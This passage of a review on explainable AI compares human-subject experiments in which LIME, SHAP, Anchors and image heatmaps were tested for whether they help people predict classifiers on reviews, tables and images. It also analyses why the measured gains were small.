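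The edits also differed in size. The program usually changed at most five words in a review, and never more than three columns in a record. The experiment can't separate the effect of unnatural edits from the effect of larger ones. Neither effect can explain a difference in the forward tests, which used real reviews and records. A fairer comparison would use human-written edits matched for size.

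People reading film reviews can also judge the sentiment themselves. Someone who reads "a cynical and serious look" may take it as a complaint and pay little attention to the weights. This doesn't seem to be the main problem, because LIME also did poorly on texts about which people have weaker intuitions. It didn't help people predict classifiers of fake hotel reviews, and it made them worse at predicting detectors of machine-written text.

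The experiments with alcohol and chemical apps isolate familiarity more directly and show that people's intuitions affect their predictions. But they used only table-like data and had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether intuitions about sentiment reduce the benefit of explanations for text.

Results can also differ as much between two tabular datasets as between a table and a text. In the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the tree worked better on the mushroom data when people could see it, while the weights worked better on the wine data when people had to remember them. The size of the numbers may be part of the reason. Simulated users who roughly multiplied and added the weights in their heads were right 62.7% of the time on mushrooms but only 48.1% on wine, which has columns with larger values. Someone choosing an explanation would have to consider details like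 the size of the numbers as well as the type of data.

### Images

Experiments with images show similarly large differences between tasks. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a neural network from 2016 that answers questions about photographs, such as "Is it raining?" Each of 280 online workers saw one question with 100 images. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

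Workers saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

- an attention map, which marked the parts of the image and the words of the question that the network had weighted most
- a Grad-CAM heatmap, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that support an answer
- a bar chart of the network's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without the answers themselves

None of these significantly improved either kind of prediction, even when workers could see the explanation while predicting. But feedback during the first 50 images raised accuracy at predicting failures by 13 points, and accuracy at naming the exact answer from 21% to 51%. Workers learned, for instance, that the network usually answered "no" to the question about rain whatever the image showed, which a heatmap of one image doesn't reveal.

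Chandrasekaran and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit because they split the workers among at least ten combinations of task and display, with an average of at most about 28 people per combination. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see imaginary patterns in the explanations.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people four heatmaps, one for each candidate class, and asked which class the model had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer just by recognizing the object. The heatmaps came from either Grad-CAM, which explained ordinary image classifiers, or BagNet, a classifier that produces its own heatmaps.

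| Images | Heatmap | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds | BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| General objects | Grad-CAM | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| General objects | BagNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

BagNet always outputs the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so someone who read the heatmaps perfectly could get every BagNet item right. People's low scores suggest that the heatmaps for the top classes looked too similar. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it shows how well people can read heatmaps but not whether heatmaps improve their predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues argue that such a group would have had no relevant information once the class names were hidden.

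HIVE also tested two prototype classifiers, but asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, not to predict them. For ProtoTree, one of the two, people's ratings of how similar two image patches looked barely correlated with the model's similarity scores (0.06). People who can't see why the model treats two patches as similar will struggle to predict how it will treat another. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the models' activation values and split the prototypes by class, so participants couldn't follow the models' process.

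### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger forward simulation test and found that heatmaps helped with two of three image tasks. The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves, leaves of one plant family from leaves of another, and kit foxes from red foxes. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with new examples. They could look back at the five latest examples while predicting, so they had less to remember than Hase and Bansal's students.

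About 30 people on each task saw each kind of heatmap, and a separate group saw none. Another group saw highlights that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case coloured regions simply made people pay more attention. These are the average scores over the three rounds for some of the displays:

| Highlights in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
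| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

For images, saliency scores pixels instead of words, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM added 21 points on huskies and wolves, where SmoothGrad also helped significantly. Saliency and SmoothGrad each added about 10 points on leaves. No method helped significantly on foxes. Grad-CAM's effect on images ranged from a 21-point gain to a 6-point loss, a wider spread than LIME's gap between reviews and income records.

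The researchers had trained the husky classifier on biased images, so it followed an unusually simple rule. It relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass instead of the animal. Grad-CAM's coarse highlights clearly mark a whole patch of snow. The leaf classifier seemed to use fine details such as veins and edges, which may be why the finer saliency maps did well with that classifier.

Colin and colleagues think that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ear, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to its width, its shape or something else. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. For foxes, the regions were very similar under every method.

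This correlation is based on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For the fox task, the researchers chose two classes that the model often confused, and its mistakes may not have followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 images. But the researchers' account may also apply to other data. An income record states each column's name and value, so a weight shows both where the evidence is and what it is. A highlighted word shows less of what the evidence is, because the word's meaning depends on the sentence.

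*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a broader review of image studies, covered 68 experiments with heatmaps. The heatmaps often had no effect or made people do worse. They helped more often when people had to predict or assess the model than when they had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the model, they helped mostly when the model was wrong. People who expect a correct output have the most to learn in those cases, for example when the model labels a husky in the snow "wolf".

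## Why the gains were small

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, the five explanation types raised people's accuracy at predicting the classifier by an average of 1.7 percentage points on film reviews and 4.7 on income records. Most later experiments on text found no clear gain. The explanations may lack the information people need, hold only for one input, or be wrong about the model. People may also forget them, misread them, or struggle with the arithmetic. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a slight benefit from some explanations.

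### Missing information

Hase and Bansal discuss two reviews from their counterfactual test, one on which explanations seemed to help and one on which they didn't.

Explanations seemed to help with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the classifier still rated positive after an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23, and the baseline plus the positive weights for "funny" and "moment" came to 1.04. The edit kept both positive words. If "bothers" has the same weight as "sucks", the total is about 0.81. The total falls below 0.5 only if "bothers" has a weight below −0.54, so a reader can predict "positive" with only a rough idea of how the classifier treats that word.

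Explanations didn't help with the "bittersweet film" review, whose output flipped to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", among other changes. The anchor, "bittersweet", gives the reader only this information:

P(positive | "bittersweet" is present) ≥ 0.95

To predict the effect of the edit, a reader needs a different number:

P(positive | "bittersweet" is absent)

If this second probability is 90%, removing the word will rarely change the output, but if it is 10%, removing the word usually will. The same anchor is compatible with either value. The software could estimate the second probability much as it estimates the first, by running the classifier on altered sentences, in this case ones that lack the word, but an anchor doesn't include it.

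Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would have to distinguish which factors are sufficient for an output and which are necessary. The two reviews illustrate this problem well, but they are weak evidence that it explains the small gains, because the researchers picked both as examples and the improvement on the "funny moment" review comes from two answers.

Decision Boundary explanations show people a set of changes that flips the output, so they should have helped most on edited inputs if the main problem was that explanations left out necessary conditions. They had the smallest gain of the five types, 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 for Anchors. The margins of error are too wide to rank the two, but the result doesn't suggest that showing people one way to flip an output is enough. As in the loan example, one counterfactual doesn't show how most other edits would affect the output.

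### Missing or unused?

People may do badly with an explanation because it lacks the information they need or because they fail to use it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates these cases by training a neural network on the material that participants would see, together with the correct answers, and testing it on new items. If the network does well and people don't, the information was available and people didn't use it. If the network also fails, the information may be missing.

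In their most informative test, participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether increasing the length would raise the price. Three groups also saw an importance score for each measurement. The scores came from LIME, SHAP, or a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. Every item had its own pricing model, so nobody could succeed by memorizing one. Each group had 20 online workers, who practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. The scores stayed in view throughout.

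| Scores shown | Network, 16 practice items | Network, 1,000 practice items | People, 15 practice items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

SHAP failed because its scores don't show whether making an item longer would raise or lower its price. In these models, the part of the price that depends on length either rises to a peak and then falls, or falls to a low point and then rises. Suppose it is −(length − 12.5)², and lengths are spread evenly from 7.5 to 17.5. This term averages about −8.3. It equals −1 at a length of 11.5 or 13.5, so SHAP gives length a score of −1 − (−8.3), or +7.3, in both cases. But making the item longer raises the price at 11.5 and lowers it at 13.5. The slope of the curve is +2 at 11.5 and −2 at 13.5, so it does distinguish the two cases. A linear model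 fitted closely around the item, as LIME's is meant to be, approximates that slope.

People used only some of the information in LIME's scores. The scores raised the network's accuracy by 39 points after 16 practice items and people's by 21 points. Individual results also varied more with LIME, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 13 to 16 in the other groups. Chen, Johnson and colleagues think many workers, but not all, worked out how to use the scores.

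Another of their tasks shows that whether an explanation lacks the necessary information depends on the question. People judged whether a model had learned from faulty income data, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. This time SHAP contained the answer, since the network was right every time when given SHAP charts covering 1,000 records. People given those charts were right 67.4% of the time. With LIME, the network was right 75.9% of the time and people 48.0%.

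A network can fail even when the explanations contain the information it needs. Chen, Johnson and colleagues repeated the furniture test with a program built from decision trees, which scored 48% with LIME after 16 practice items and over 99% after 64. LIME's scores contained the answer, but the program needed more examples to learn to use them. For SHAP, the calculation above is better evidence of missing information than the network's low score.

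The researchers also compared a network with Hase and Bansal's students on the income records, but the two had different tasks. After 16 practice records, the network scored 94.2% with LIME and 82.3% without explanations. With LIME, it saw the explanation of each record it was predicting, including LIME's estimate of the output. When it saw only LIME's weights, it scored 86.3%. Students in the forward test saw no explanations of the test records, so we can't tell from the network's scores how much the students could have learned from the 16 explained records.

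### Applying a local explanation to a new input

A forward test requires people to use explanations of some inputs to predict the classifier's output on others. Accuracy hardly rose in the 2020 forward tests, perhaps because local explanations don't apply to other inputs, or perhaps because people forgot the explanations.

The networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained to imitate BERT help separate these causes, because a network doesn't forget its training examples the way a person does. LIME's highlights didn't help these networks predict BERT's outputs for new reviews, so the highlights seem to have contained little useful information for that task. But the networks already matched BERT more than 91% of the time without highlights, which left little room for improvement.

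If the local nature of explanations were the main obstacle, weights that stay the same for every input should help. Arora and colleagues tested such weights in the hotel-review study. These are their estimates of the difference in simulation accuracy from a group without explanations:

| Weights shown | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression's own weights | +2.3 | −2.1 to +6.7 |
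| Linear imitation of BERT | +3.4 | −2.0 to +8.8 |
| Linear imitation of BERT, plus cue words | −1.7 | −6.9 to +3.6 |

A modest benefit is possible, but none of the three estimates is clearly above zero. The imitation's weights and cue words helped people edit reviews to flip BERT's output, but LIME did not. A lack of general information may therefore be a bigger obstacle to editing a review than to predicting BERT's output for it.

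Local explanations may carry over better to new records in tables, where every record has the same columns. The CoAX study's gain on records with hidden weights is some evidence of this.

### Forgetting

Some of Hase and Bansal's students complained of forgetting what they had learned, but we can't tell from their complaints how much accuracy they lost. The best measurement comes from Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who found that hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Forgetting therefore seems to be a serious problem for only some explanations.

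Imperfect memory may do less harm with feature attribution than with other explanation types, partly because users need only a rough impression of each weight. When the researchers made their simulated users' memory worse, accuracy fell least with feature attribution.

The hotel-review study mixed test reviews in with the training reviews, and explanations still didn't improve simulation accuracy. This suggests that forgetting wasn't the only obstacle, but no group did all the training first, so we can't tell what effect the mixing had. In other experiments, people didn't have to remember the explanation. For example, the heatmaps and bar charts in the study of questions about photographs stayed in view, and they didn't significantly improve people's predictions.

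### Mental arithmetic

To predict an output from weights, a person has to combine them, which for a hotel review would mean adding up a number for nearly every word. Even the logistic regression's weights weren't quite enough, because the model multiplied each one by a measure of how often the word occurred in the review and how rare it was in the whole collection. Arora and colleagues showed people the weights but not these multipliers.

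Arora and colleagues also describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people could predict a linear model's estimates of house prices when the model used two features but not when it used eight. In pilot tests for the furniture study, Chen, Johnson and colleagues found that people struggled with three or more features, so the study used only two.

The number of features doesn't always matter. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations with three weights and those with six. Their participants only had to choose between two outputs, and many may have skipped the arithmetic and gone by the most influential columns. The simulation suggests this can be a good strategy on some data. Simulated users did 25 points better on the wine data with feature attribution than when they roughly multiplied and added, but 10 points worse on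 the mushroom data. These figures depend on the program's assumptions about how people calculate.

People can also fail when there is no arithmetic to do. In the furniture test, the sign of a single number was enough to answer almost every question, yet people given LIME's scores were wrong about 30% of the time. Anchors gives rules, which don't require addition either, and it produced no clear gain in the 2020 experiment. Difficult sums probably lower people's accuracy with long lists of weights, but they can't explain the small gains across all types of explanation.

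### Explanations that are wrong about the model

An explanation can also mislead people because it is wrong, as LIME's seems to have been for the "bittersweet" review.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such errors by making explanations wrong by a known amount. The 200 participants saw randomly wandering line charts, each with a peak or a valley added somewhere. An invented AI system labelled charts with an added peak "Class A" and those with an added valley "Class B". The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the heatmap to know which one determined the label.

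A fully correct heatmap marked the right stretch of the line, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. Participants had to learn that from 20 practice charts with feedback. They then predicted the labels of 20 more charts with heatmaps but no feedback. This design let people see the explanation during the test without giving away the answer. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that part of it marked the wrong stretch.

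| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Participants | Simulation accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so people learned almost nothing from heatmaps that were 70% correct or worse. They were about 15 points less accurate with 70% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones, so the errors did matter. But even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly. Some charts may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, but many of the other 28 participants scored close to chance.

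Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the bad ones made people worse at predicting or just failed to help. The four levels are also hard to compare with real explanations because, as Baer and colleagues point out, the measured correctness of a method such as LIME depends on which of many competing measures researchers use. The errors in real explanations may also differ in kind from a shifted heatmap.

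The hotel-review study found something similar with a real classifier. The logistic regression's own weights are necessarily an accurate description of it, but showing them to people still didn't clearly help. Inaccurate explanations can prevent people from learning, but correcting them may not produce large gains.

### Misreading the display

Some people may misunderstand a correct explanation. In a pilot of the furniture study, Chen, Johnson and colleagues correctly told participants that a positive importance score meant that the measurement's value contributed to a high price. Many participants thought this meant that increasing the measurement would raise the price further. Several said they were using "the strategy provided by the instructions", although the instructions hadn't given one. The researchers shortened the definition for the main study so that people would learn from the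 feedback instead.

This confuses a contribution with the effect of a change, as happened with "not funny". The confusion misleads people most with SHAP, whose scores measure contributions. The participants' reading would be roughly right for a method whose scores approximate slopes. So the same instructions could help people use one explanation and mislead them about another, even when both are shown as columns of numbers in the same format.

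In the line-chart study, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI system used, and 23 of the 200 described only the heatmap, not the line underneath. They wrote, for instance, that the system focused on the "hot areas". Only six of the 23 had seen fully correct heatmaps, so this kind of misreading can explain at most six of the 28 people who did less well with correct heatmaps. People who saw misplaced heatmaps may instead have described the colours because they could find no pattern in the line.

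People often don't notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. When heatmaps were 70% correct, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI system worked, and when heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% agreed, although both groups performed close to chance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. People who feel they understand have little reason to look for another way to read the display.

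Some people could predict the labels but couldn't describe the rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern, such as the overall trend, and two described no pattern. Written answers are an imperfect guide to how people read a display, because some people may have learned to recognize the right shapes without being able to put them into words.

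### Too few participants

A small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't push it towards zero. Small experiments can therefore explain why researchers found few significant gains, but not why the average gains were small.

Hase and Bansal's margins of error for most methods were around 9 points or more. A margin of 9 points corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points requires a standard error of about 1.8 (5 ÷ 2.8). Reducing the standard error that much would take six to seven times as much data for each method, with more test items as well as more participants.

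Even studies with larger groups can miss differences of this size. Baer and colleagues had about 50 people per group and couldn't tell whether heatmaps that were 85% correct were worse than fully correct ones. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Individuals differed so much that a study would need about 160 people per group to reliably detect a true difference of 6.6 points, according to a rough calculation from the published standard deviations.

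Smaller groups are enough to detect larger effects. The furniture study detected LIME's 21-point advantage with 20 people per group, and Colin and colleagues found a gain of the same size from heatmaps of huskies and wolves with about 30 per group. The experiments on film and hotel reviews would very probably have detected a 20-point gain in accuracy from LIME, but they could easily have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

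### Which causes researchers have tested directly

Of the possible causes, Baer and colleagues tested inaccurate explanations most directly, by changing only the position of the heatmap. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested forgetting almost as directly, by showing the same people the same explanation on some items and hiding it on others. Chen, Johnson and colleagues tested for missing information by comparing people against a network given the same material. Their furniture study also shows most clearly that people can have enough information and fail to use it, though it doesn't show why they fail.

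The evidence on the other causes is less direct. Arora and colleagues compared local with global weights, but the two also came from different methods and highlighted different words. Trees and weights differ in how much arithmetic they require, but also in how much people have to remember and how well the explanation fits the data. The evidence on misreading comes from pilot tests and written answers. Researchers could test the effect of misreading by giving two groups the same scores with different instructions and comparing how well each group predicts the model.
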